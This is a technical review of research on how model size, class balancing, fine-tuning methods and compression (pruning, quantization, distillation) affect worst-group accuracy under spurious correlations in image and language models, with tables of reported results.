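The 13B model had a clearly larger drop in eight of the twelve combinations of dataset and cue, a smaller drop in three (all on the emotions data), and practically the same drop in one. The worst result was for "honestly" on Yelp, where the 13B model scored 0.723 when the cue held and 0.161 when it was reversed.

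This is weak evidence that size hurts, because the 7B model may not have learned the Yelp task well. With the cue intact it scored 0.514, below the 0.625 of the much smaller BERT base. A model that has learned little from its training data will also have learned little about the cue, so its small drop could reflect poor fine-tuning rather than robustness. The reversed sets also differ from a rare group because they change the cue throughout the test set.

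Llama 3 8B, a newer model trained on more and better data, had a smaller drop on Yelp than Llama 2 7B for synonyms and categories of words, but a larger one for style. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtle cues more easily and so rely on them more.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, covered a much wider range of sizes, with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest is from Llama 3.2 and the others are from Llama 3.1, so they are not quite a single family. The researchers trained each model on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted pattern, then tested it on a broader range of examples.

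The experiments used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. DPO and KTO also learn from bad answers, making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. In one arithmetic task, the pattern was that every correct answer was between 1 and 5. In one question-answering task, the good answer in every planted example was "no answer". Each entry gives accuracy with 10% and then with 90% planted examples.

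| Task | Method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | supervised | 48.2 → 54.6% | 51.0 → 62.6% | 62.2 → 75.8% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | DPO | 69.2 → 68.8% | 80.2 → 79.6% | 86.6 → 85.4% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | KTO | 71.4 → 68.2% | 81.0 → 75.2% | 87.6 → 82.0% |
| Questions, always "no answer" | supervised | 44.2 → 12.2% | 48.2 → 13.3% | 47.2 → 7.0% |
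| Questions, always "no answer" | DPO | 26.7 → 26.9% | 31.3 → 25.0% | 34.8 → 33.3% |
| Questions, always "no answer" | KTO | 28.2 → 21.9% | 29.7 → 6.9% | 34.1 → 31.2% |

The 70B model was the most accurate at arithmetic in every row, as expected, since it was better at arithmetic to begin with. But it was no more robust than the smaller models as the planted pattern became more common. With KTO, the 70B model lost 5.6 points, the 8B model 5.8 and the 3B model 3.2. On the "no answer" task, the effect of model size depended on the training method. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70B model lost 40 points, more than either smaller model, and ended with the lowest accuracy of the three. With DPO and KTO it lost at most 3 points, while the 8B model lost 6 with DPO and 23 with KTO.

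Accuracy on the "no answer" task is close to a WGA, though none of these accuracies is strictly one. The test covers a broader range of answers, and in the 90% condition only a tenth of the training examples reflected that range. Test accuracy therefore largely measures how well a model learned from this minority. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model learned least from it. Shuieh and colleagues say that larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive. They list one learning rate and one number of epochs per method, without separate settings for each model size, so the 70B result could be due as much to poorly suited settings as to size.

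## How class balancing and the fine-tuning method change the effect of size

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on CelebA without balancing the classes, which have nearly six faces without blond hair for every blond one. Larger networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy (WGA) as smaller ones. LaBonte and colleagues suspected that the imbalance had made these results too pessimistic about size. In 2024 they repeated the comparison with balanced classes and newer networks, and found that larger networks usually had higher WGA, but only with the right kind of balancing.

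### Eleven pretrained networks

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters, on the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million parameters, on the text datasets CivilComments and MultiNLI. (The 109 million is from their table; their text gives 101 million as the upper limit.) Every size within a family had the same pretraining data.

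They updated all the weights and never stopped training early, so that the results would include the full effect of overfitting. On CelebA, they trained for about three times as many updates as usual. They trained each network on the unbalanced data and with three kinds of class balancing: subsampling, upsampling (drawing examples of the rare label more often) and upweighting (multiplying the loss on those examples).

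With suitable balancing, WGA generally rose with size:

| Dataset | Networks | WGA up to the interpolation threshold | WGA beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-V2 | rises | keeps rising |
| CelebA | ConvNeXt-V2 | rises | keeps rising |
| CivilComments | BERT | rises | falls slightly |
| MultiNLI | BERT | rises | no network reached the threshold |

Without class balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased, and the largest declines were on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer tracking only the average would have missed this.

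WGA rose by up to 12% in networks that interpolated their training data and by up to 40% in networks that did not, apparently in percentage points. The 40% probably comes from MultiNLI, where the smallest BERT has only 4.4 million parameters and BERT did not interpolate at any size. That figure is weak evidence about either balancing or spurious correlations, because the MultiNLI labels are already balanced and negation words explain little of the failure there. The 12% is a better guide to how size affects networks that interpolate.

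LaBonte and colleagues do not know why CivilComments behaves differently from the two image datasets after interpolation. They suggest that the spurious attribute may be less informative relative to the core feature in the image datasets, as in the milder settings of the 2020 simulation, but they did not test this. They also used the same learning rate for every model size, so some of the differences between sizes may come from how well that rate suited each network.

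These results conflict less with the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues than they might seem to. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm from larger networks in that study to ordinary training on imbalanced classes, but it appeared only with group reweighting. In both studies, giving rare examples extra weight did little for large networks that had fitted their training data, and discarding common examples worked better on CelebA. In the 2024 study, however, the networks started from pretrained weights and the balancing used only class labels.

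### Why repeating the rare label can backfire

With both upsampling and upweighting, test worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without balancing, which LaBonte and colleagues call "catastrophic collapse".

They believe the cause is overfitting to the minority group within the rare label, which is blond men on CelebA. Upsampling makes half of all draws blond, although only 15% of the faces are. Over 20 passes through the data, each blond face comes up about 67 times and each non-blond face about 12 times. On CivilComments, each toxic comment comes up about 88 times and each non-toxic comment about 11 times. With this much repetition, the network can learn to recognise the 1,387 photographs of blond men instead of learning what blond hair looks like on a man.

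The group proportions cannot explain the collapse. Upsampling and subsampling both raise the share of blond men among the training draws to 2.9%, yet the collapse did not occur with subsampling on CelebA. Upsampling reaches this share by repeating blond faces, whereas subsampling removes non-blond faces.

A second reason to expect a collapse is that loss weights stop mattering once a network fits its training data. With long enough training, a network trained with upweighting should approach the solution it would have reached without it. Upsampling has the same effect as upweighting on average, so the same should apply to it.

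The collapse can also make size look harmful. Larger networks usually fit their training data in fewer passes, so after a fixed number of passes a large network may be further into the collapse than a small one. This could plausibly explain the falling curves under upsampling and upweighting, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test it by comparing networks at equal training loss.

Stopping early appears to prevent much of the damage. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), a ResNet-50 trained with upsampling and no early stopping had a WGA of 67.2% on CelebA, and a BERT had 61.4% on CivilComments. With early stopping, class-balanced networks from other studies reached 76.8% on CelebA and 78.9% on CivilComments. However, those studies also tuned more settings and chose the stopping point with group labels, which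 a developer often lacks.

### When discarding examples helps

Idrissi and colleagues advised against subsampling the classes, but LaBonte and colleagues found that it can be the best method, depending on which classes contain the minority groups.

On CelebA, subsampling keeps all the blond men, the only small group, because they have the rare label. On Waterbirds, it discards about 70% of the landbirds on water because they have the common label. This reduces the number of training images in which the bird doesn't match its background from 240 to about 112, which lowers WGA.

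LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed combining the two methods. They discard some examples of the common label to reduce the imbalance, then upsample the rare label until the classes are balanced. On CivilComments, reducing the imbalance to 3:1 worked best, so each toxic comment was sampled three times as often as each non-toxic one, instead of nearly eight times with upsampling alone. On Waterbirds, the best ratio was 2:1, which keeps about 111 images of landbirds on water.

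For the largest ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT models, the best worst-group accuracies were 81.1% on Waterbirds (2:1 mixture), 74.1% on CelebA (plain subsampling) and 77.6% on CivilComments (3:1 mixture). Upsampling reached 79.9% on Waterbirds, so the mixture added only 1.2 points there. A developer can choose between these methods without group labels. On each dataset, LaBonte and colleagues selected the same method whether they used accuracy on the worst label or accuracy on the worst group.

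### The ResNet series with balanced labels

LaBonte and colleagues also used their own training settings to rerun the pretrained ResNet series from Pham's team, which ranges from 18 to 152 layers (11.2 to 58.1 million parameters). They tested it with and without class balancing, and with both full fine-tuning and a linear probe.

On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of size much larger for both methods. On CelebA, balancing raised WGA at every size but left the curve as flat as before. The ConvNeXt-V2 networks improved with size on CelebA, so the flat curves in Pham's study depended on architecture as well as class imbalance. Swin Transformer, an image transformer tested at three sizes from 29 to 88 million parameters, showed the same pattern as ConvNeXt-V2.

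### What each fine-tuning method leaves unchanged

Several methods change more of a pretrained network than a linear probe does but less than full fine-tuning does. Researchers have tested these methods over very different ranges of model size.

| Method | What it trains | What it leaves unchanged | Sizes with worst-group results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | nothing | several, in the ResNet, ConvNeXt-V2, Swin and BERT families |
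| Linear probe | a new output layer | all pretrained features | several: five ResNets and the four DINOv2 sizes of Rammohan and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | all weights, then the output layer again | the fine-tuned features, in the second stage | dozens of networks, compared by accuracy and not by size |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | small additions to some weight matrices, and an output layer | the original weights, although the features shift | four models of different designs, on demographic groups |
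| Low-rank correction of the output layer | all weights, then a small addition to the output layer | the fine-tuned features, in the second stage | three ResNet depths and two BERT sizes |
| Whitening before a probe | all weights, then an output layer on rescaled features | the information in the fine-tuned features | one size per architecture |

With a linear probe, a larger network can help only if its pretrained features already separate the labels better. With full fine-tuning, a larger network can also learn better features from the new data, but it has more capacity to memorize the rare examples.

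### Refitting the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) popularized last-layer retraining in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a new output layer to each of ten group-balanced samples of held-out data and averaged the weights.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues then used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to measure the quality of a network's features. In the balanced examples the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label, so the new layer gains little from using it. WGA after refitting therefore measures how well the features encode the core property, regardless of how the original output layer used them.

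After refitting, WGA rose linearly with average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the relation had been loose, and also on a dataset of satellite images. Refitting raised the WGA of a ConvNeXt-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k, from 88.9% to 97.2% on Waterbirds. The same network reached 92.2% on CelebA, where the most accurate networks had scored between 40% and 50% before refitting. The more accurate networks had thus learned better core features, but their output layers gave those features too little weight.

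The exception was a dataset of chest X-rays, where refitting rarely helped. Izmailov and colleagues took this to mean that the networks already weighted their features well.

The line relates WGA to accuracy, not size. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so the result suggests that size would help after refitting. However, the 78 networks also differed in design and pretraining data.

The fine-tuning method mattered much less to the features. Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group. Before the output layer was refitted, a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds had a WGA of 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, the WGA was 91.1% with ERM and 90.0% with group DRO. They also found that reweighted networks whose WGA had fallen late in training did about as well after refitting as networks whose training was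 stopped early. Much of the collapse under class balancing may therefore happen in the output layer rather than in the features.

Penalties on large weights also seem to act mainly on the output layer. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained with no penalty had the lowest WGA before refitting, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterward.

Izmailov and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with others pretrained on ImageNet-1k in four ways, one with labels and three without. The network trained from random weights was far behind on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and less far behind on CelebA. Pretraining with labels worked best, but the other three kinds were close, so whether a network was pretrained mattered more than which of the four kinds of pretraining it had.

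### What last-layer retraining needs

Balancing the held-out examples by group requires group labels, so LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar asked in 2023 how much of the benefit remains when the balancing uses only the class labels. They tested a ResNet-50 on the image datasets and a BERT on the text datasets, with these WGAs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
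| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer refitted on class-balanced data | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer refitted on group-balanced data | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Refitting with balanced labels beat class-balanced ERM on three datasets. This has been called a "free lunch" because it needs no group labels or additional data.

Later work by an overlapping team attributed the gain mostly to better group balance in the held-out set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set. On the benchmarks' own group proportions, refitting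 without class balancing was never clearly better than ERM.

The 2023 gains had two sources. The held-out images for Waterbirds came from its validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison networks had used upsampling and had probably collapsed. Hill and colleagues showed that refitting can repair this damage. They refitted the output layer with balanced labels in networks that had collapsed under upweighting on CelebA, and recovered the WGA of the best class-balanced networks. A linear fit on frozen features did not have the same instability.

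Hill and colleagues first suspected a different mechanism, in which the features of each label shrink to a single point during training and the new output layer then converges to the max-margin classifier. But the features had not shrunk to a point after more than three times the usual number of steps, and the refitted output layers were still some distance from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number.

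The second finding also matters for the theory of why larger models fail. The 2020 theorem and the argument about vanishing group weights describe the limit of infinitely many training steps. If real output layers stop well short of that limit, the group weights may still have some effect in a network that fits its training data, and the theory could overstate the harm.

Hill and colleagues used only ResNet-50 and BERT Base, and the 2023 study also used one image network and one BERT model. Hill and colleagues' account suggests that a larger network should benefit from refitting as much as a smaller one if the held-out data are equally well balanced, but these studies did not test that.

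### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA changes a network's features but limits how. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times k}$$

Here $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than both. A matrix with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights, while a correction of rank 8 has only 12,288, about 2% as many. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of the same rank has about 0.4% as many. So at a fixed rank, a larger model has proportionally less freedom to change during fine-tuning, and scaling up with LoRA differs from scaling up with full fine-tuning.

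Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two image transformers, ViT-Base and Swin-v2-Large, and two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The tasks included guessing age or gender from a face and detecting hate speech. The paper measures the lowest accuracy on any demographic subgroup, such as people of one race, rather than on any combination of a label and a spurious attribute.

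LoRA did not consistently do worse than full fine-tuning on the worst subgroup. In the age task with ViT-Base, it was less accurate on Black people's faces, but this difference disappeared with the stronger Swin-v2-Large. That could be an effect of size, but the two networks also have different architectures. LoRA's rank made little difference.

*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite effect of rank. In its classification experiments, lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and developers typically use low ranks. The two findings may be compatible, because Ding and colleagues made sure that LoRA matched the overall accuracy of full fine-tuning, which required a higher rank on some tasks. If the rank is too low to fit the data, the rare examples are probably the first that the model fails to learn.

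Neither paper varies the size of one model family while using LoRA, so they cannot show how LoRA changes the trend with size.

### A low-rank correction to the output layer

Limiting the rank can also help rare groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced MARLA, which adjusts only the output layer, whereas LoRA changes the weights inside the network.

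They first fine-tune a network with ERM on 80% of the training set. They then weight each example in the other 20% by $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on examples with low $p$. Next, they find the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and learn a correction to the output scores that uses only those directions. With ten directions and two labels, the correction has 20 trainable numbers, while a new output layer on a ResNet-50 has more than 4,000.

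The small correction gave higher worst-group accuracy than retraining the whole output layer. On Waterbirds, it reached 90.1%, compared with 82.0% for retraining. On CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays with some rare diseases, it reached 75.3%, compared with 56.4%. Retraining the whole layer can also move it in directions unrelated to the errors.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tried deeper ResNets. The table gives WGAs for ERM and for ERM with the correction.

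| Dataset | Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 68.7% | 72.2% |
| Waterbirds | corrected | 90.1% | 79.1% | 81.5% |
| CelebA | ERM | 57.6% | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| CelebA | corrected | 82.8% | 78.3% | 73.1% |
| CheXpert | ERM | 41.7% | 28.8% | 24.6% |
| CheXpert | corrected | 75.3% | 76.3% | 77.1% |

With ordinary training, the deeper networks had clearly lower worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA and CheXpert, although their average accuracy rose slightly. This fits LaBonte and colleagues' finding that size can hurt when models are trained on imbalanced labels without correcting for the imbalance. With the correction, depth no longer lowered WGA on CheXpert, but it still did on CelebA.

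The comparison across columns is only approximate. The ResNet-50 figures come from separate experiments run without group labels, and the paper does not specify whether group labels guided the tuning of the deeper networks. The 11-point fall on Waterbirds from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 is large enough to suggest that something other than depth changed. Between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a table, the changes on Waterbirds and CheXpert with the correction are small, and the 5-point fall on CelebA is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

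On MultiNLI, replacing BERT Base with BERT Large raised WGA from 66.4% to 73.0% with ERM and from 69.7% to 74.3% with the correction. The correction therefore improved the larger model less, by 1.3 points compared with 3.3. Gourabathina and colleagues note that the correction cannot supply a core feature that the network's representation lacks, so it still depends on the quality of the pretrained and fine-tuned features.

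### Whitening the features

Even with balanced labels, a network's features can favour the majority group. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread along the direction in which they vary most. Within each label, the minority group almost always spread at least as widely as the majority group, and the label with the larger difference in spread usually had the larger accuracy gap. A group that spreads more widely is likely to have more examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary. They tested only one size each of ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT, so it is unknown whether the difference in spread shrinks as networks grow.

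A linear probe also responds to the spread of the features as a whole, for a reason that Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive from the max-margin classifier. That classifier separates the training data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose that $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$, and that $v_k$ is the weight the classifier would give that direction if every direction had variance 1. Then the quantity it minimizes is

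$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

To contribute equally to the probe's output, a direction with variance 25 therefore needs a squared weight 25 times smaller than a direction with variance 1. If the background of a photograph causes more variation in the features than the bird does, the probe will rely more on the background, even if both separate the labels equally well. A penalty on large weights also favors high-variance directions.

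Whitening removes this preference. It rotates and rescales the features so that every direction has variance 1 and the features are uncorrelated. It doesn't require group labels or knowledge of the spurious attribute.

Holstege and colleagues proved a formula for how much the core and spurious features contribute to the classifier's score after whitening, in a version of the 2020 synthetic data with more noise features than examples. With the values from their simulation (a spurious attribute that matches the label 90% of the time, and little noise in either feature), the core feature contributes about 0.97 and the spurious one about 0.02. Multiplying the spurious feature by a larger constant does not change these contributions, but without whitening it makes the classifier rely on that feature more.

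Holstege and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and a BERT on MultiNLI, and fitted class-balanced probes on the resulting features. Whitening raised WGA on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over a probe on unprocessed features, and it also helped significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the whitened probe relied on lower-variance directions, as intended, but its WGA was about the same. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and may even be necessary for judging some pairs. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining on group-balanced data helped on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets.

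Holstege and colleagues repeated the probe experiments with a vision transformer and DeBERTa and got similar results, but they used only one size of each. Size could matter for whitening because wider networks produce more features. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features and a ResNet-50 has 2,048, while Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. As the number of features approaches the number of examples, the estimated variance in some directions gets close to zero, and whitening then magnifies the noise in those directions. To limit this, they adjust the variance estimates. In their synthetic data, the adjusted version still beat ordinary training by a wide margin when there were more features than examples.

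## Shrinking a trained model: compression and the rare group

In the comparisons so far, each network learned at its own size, so a small network and a large one could differ in what they had learned as well as in how much they could store. Compression holds more of this constant by removing capacity from a network that is already trained, so the full and reduced versions share the same pretraining data. If the reduced version does just as well on the rare group, the network did not need the extra capacity once it had learned the task. This comparison cannot show what a small network would have learned by itself, because the compressed one starts from what the large network learned.

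Four methods of compressing a trained model are common. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network, such as layers. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Vocabulary transfer gives a language model a new, usually shorter, list of words and word pieces suited to the task, which shrinks the table of numbers the model uses to represent them.

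### Eighteen versions of BERT

*Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) is the broadest test of compression on rare groups. It compares BERT Base with 18 versions of it: seven they describe as distilled, four with pruned attention heads (the units that let each word draw on the others), three with 8-bit weights and four with new vocabularies. They fine-tuned the models with ERM, without balancing the labels, and averaged five runs of each version.

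Their datasets were MultiNLI, the four-group version of CivilComments, and SCOTUS, a set of US Supreme Court opinions. In SCOTUS, the label is the area of law and the attribute is whether the decision was liberal or conservative, so the 11 areas make 22 groups. The table gives WGA in percent for some of the models.

| Version | File size | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
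| BERT Base, uncompressed | 438 MB | 64.1 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| DistilBERT | 268 MB | 58.4 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 268 MB | 72.7 | 52.7 | 29.8 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 57 MB | 57.7 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| 20% of attention heads pruned | 416 MB | 61.2 | 56.6 | 44.0 |
| 80% of attention heads pruned | 347 MB | 52.6 | 52.9 | 33.3 |
| 8-bit, rounded after fine-tuning | 183 MB | 57.6 | 35.2 | 16.4 |
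| 8-bit, fine-tuned to allow for rounding | 183 MB | 57.3 | 60.2 | 43.2 |
| Vocabulary cut to a quarter | 368 MB | 63.9 | 52.1 | 40.4 |

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was lower than BERT Base's in 16 of the 18 compressed versions on MultiNLI and in 17 on SCOTUS, but higher in 11 on CivilComments. Gee and colleagues conclude that WGA depends on the compression method as well as model size. For example, two 8-bit models on CivilComments had the same file size and nearly the same average accuracy (92.4% and 92.5%), but their WGAs were 35.2% and 60.2%. Only the model with the higher WGA could adjust its weights to the rounding during fine-tuning.

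Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT Base easily overfits CivilComments and that a smaller model therefore generalizes better across groups. Label imbalance might also explain the result. Both rare groups consist of toxic comments, which make up only 11% of the test set. If compression shifts a model's scores slightly towards "toxic" or "not toxic", WGA can change a lot while average accuracy barely changes. Gee and colleagues did not test this. However, LaBonte and colleagues reached a WGA of 77.6% on the same four groups by balancing the labels, a larger gain than any form of compression gave.

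The SCOTUS figures are much less reliable because the smallest test group has three cases, so a single case changes its accuracy by 33 points. The zeros are more informative than the differences between the other scores, since a zero means in all five runs the model got every case in some group wrong. Gee and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that a model needs some minimum size to fit the rarest groups.

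They also pruned individual weights instead of whole attention heads. Removing 40% of the weights raised WGA from 64.1% to 67.3% on MultiNLI and from 52.2% to 58.3% on CivilComments, while lowering average accuracy by less than a point. Removing 80% lowered WGA on MultiNLI to 40.3%, but average accuracy also fell, from 82.6% to 74.3%, so the damage was easy to notice from the average.

### Which of the small models were compressed

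Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, pretrained four of the seven "distilled" models (BERT Medium, Small, Mini and Tiny) as small models from the start, rather than compressing BERT Base. The model card for Google's *BERT Miniatures* describes the same standard training recipe and recommends distillation as a later step. These four models therefore belong with the separately pretrained BERT series of LaBonte and colleagues.

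These four models produced the steepest decline on MultiNLI, with WGAs of 55.5%, 47.4%, 40.5% and 19.3% from largest to smallest. Of the other 14 versions, 12 still have lower WGA than BERT Base on MultiNLI, but none falls below 52.6%. On CivilComments, seven of the 14 have higher WGA than BERT Base.

The mislabelled models allow a rough comparison between compressing a large model and training a small one. On MultiNLI, the four-layer TinyBERT, with 14 million parameters, had a WGA 17 points higher than BERT Mini, with 11 million. That gap may be inflated, because the TinyBERT weights may already have been distilled on MultiNLI. Gee and colleagues suspect this of the published six-layer TinyBERT, which reached 72.7%, because the six-layer version they distilled themselves using Wikipedia text reached only 54.0%. DistilBERT, with 67 million parameters, was only 3 points ahead of BERT Medium,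 with 41 million.

### What students inherit

Research on distillation has mostly found that students do worse than their teachers on examples that break a spurious correlation. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students often agreed with their teachers on ordinary test data but diverged from them on data where the correlation had changed. Students and teachers agreed more when they were closer in size, and a more capable teacher did not always produce a more robust student. Similarly, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues found in *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?* that distilled and pruned versions of models such as BERT scored about as well as the originals on ordinary test data but clearly worse on adversarial test sets.

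*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2024) measured WGA directly on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, using several teachers for each student. Standard distillation from these teachers lowered WGA by up to 10%. Refitting the teachers' output layers on group-balanced data before distillation gave the students much higher WGA. A student can therefore inherit a bias that lies only in its teacher's output layer.

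### The earlier finding that pruning hurts rare examples

The concern about compression and rare groups goes back to *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020). They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize blond hair on CelebA and gradually removed weights during training. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the new errors were spread unevenly across groups. The table shows the error in each group, calculated from the paper's baseline rates and relative increases.

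| Group | Error, no pruning | Error, 95% pruned | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |
| Men without blond hair | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Women without blond hair | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6% |

Error for men without blond hair, one of the largest groups, rose by half a percentage point, which Hooker and colleagues emphasize as a 50% increase. For blond men, the rarest group, WGA fell from about 37% to 32%. Accuracy for blond women, who make up 14% of the training set, fell even more, by nearly 8 points. Because pruning hurt accuracy for blond people of both sexes, much of the harm seems to depend on the rarity of the label rather than of the group. Balancing the labels might have reduced it, but the study used ordinary training.

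Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images whose most common predicted label changed after pruning. With 90% of the weights removed, there were 3,229 such images, and rare attributes were overrepresented among them. The unpruned networks labelled only about half of these images correctly, so pruning mainly changed predictions that were already unreliable.

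Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, attribute such disparities to two properties of a group: the size of its gradient and its distance from the decision boundary. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the change that pruning makes to them, then for small changes

$$L_g(\theta+\delta)-L_g(\theta)\approx\nabla L_g(\theta)\cdot\delta$$

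Pruning applies the same $\delta$ to every group, but the gradient $\nabla L_g$ tends to be larger for a group the network has not fitted well, so that group's loss can change more. Examples close to the decision boundary also need only a small shift in score to change their predicted label. The results Gee and colleagues got from moderate pruning are consistent with this account, because they fine-tuned the network again after pruning, which can repair some of the damage, and because the approximation allows the loss to fall as well as rise.

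### Quantized models that link images and text

Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantization methods to ten models of the CLIP type. They tested them on photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. Their measure is the relative gap

$$\mathrm{RSG}=\frac{A_N-A_C}{A_N}$$

where $A_N$ is accuracy with usual backgrounds and $A_C$ accuracy with unusual ones. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% give a gap of 25%. The table shows how many points quantization added to the gap.

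| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding after training | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Training that allows for rounding | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotating the features first, then training | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Quantization often left other properties unchanged or improved them, including resistance to image noise. Bouguerra and colleagues explain both effects by the size of the rounding error relative to the signal. Rounding obscures low-variance directions in feature space, which carry fine detail, and leaves high-variance directions mostly intact. The model may rely on fine detail to identify an animal in an unusual place. This resembles the preference for high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues found in linear probes.

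Some methods save computation by discarding parts of the input image instead of the model's weights. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, discarded half the image patches and measured WGA on eight datasets. Five standard methods changed it by −7% to +2% on average, in relative terms. A method that kept the patches most similar to a text prompt lowered it by 37%. On Waterbirds, the background patches matched a prompt such as "a photo of a bird" better than the bird did, so this method tends to discard the bird.

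### Language and speech models with billions of parameters

Researchers have rarely measured strict worst-group accuracy in compressed large language models, so the evidence comes from related measures. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on toxic comments that mention identity groups. Its score measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones across those groups, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Five kinds of quantization changed the score by at most 0.008 for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which started near 0.74. Gemma's score changed by up to 0.074, but it started at 0.487, no better than guessing.

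Results differ on whether compression harms rare groups more. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on well-known and obscure entities, before and after compression. The uncompressed models were about 30 points more accurate on the well-known ones. These stayed ahead after mild compression, but under heavier compression they often lost a larger share of their original accuracy. Among languages, the less common ones lost more. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found that the languages with the lowest translation scores before quantization had the largest drops. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that English scores changed little on a multiple-choice test, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 3.6% on Hindi and Yoruba, below the 10%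 expected from guessing.

A test of stereotypes comes closer to the worst-group setting than a test of obscure facts or uncommon languages, which are rare but involve no spurious attribute that points to the wrong label. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, gave pruned models questions whose text did not contain enough information to answer, and counted how often they chose the stereotyped answer instead of "unknown". With half its weights removed by a method called Wanda, Mistral 7B chose the stereotyped answer 52% of the time, up from 28%, although its general language ability had barely declined. The same pruning left the rates of Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5 almost unchanged, but removing 70% of the weights raised the rate in all three models.

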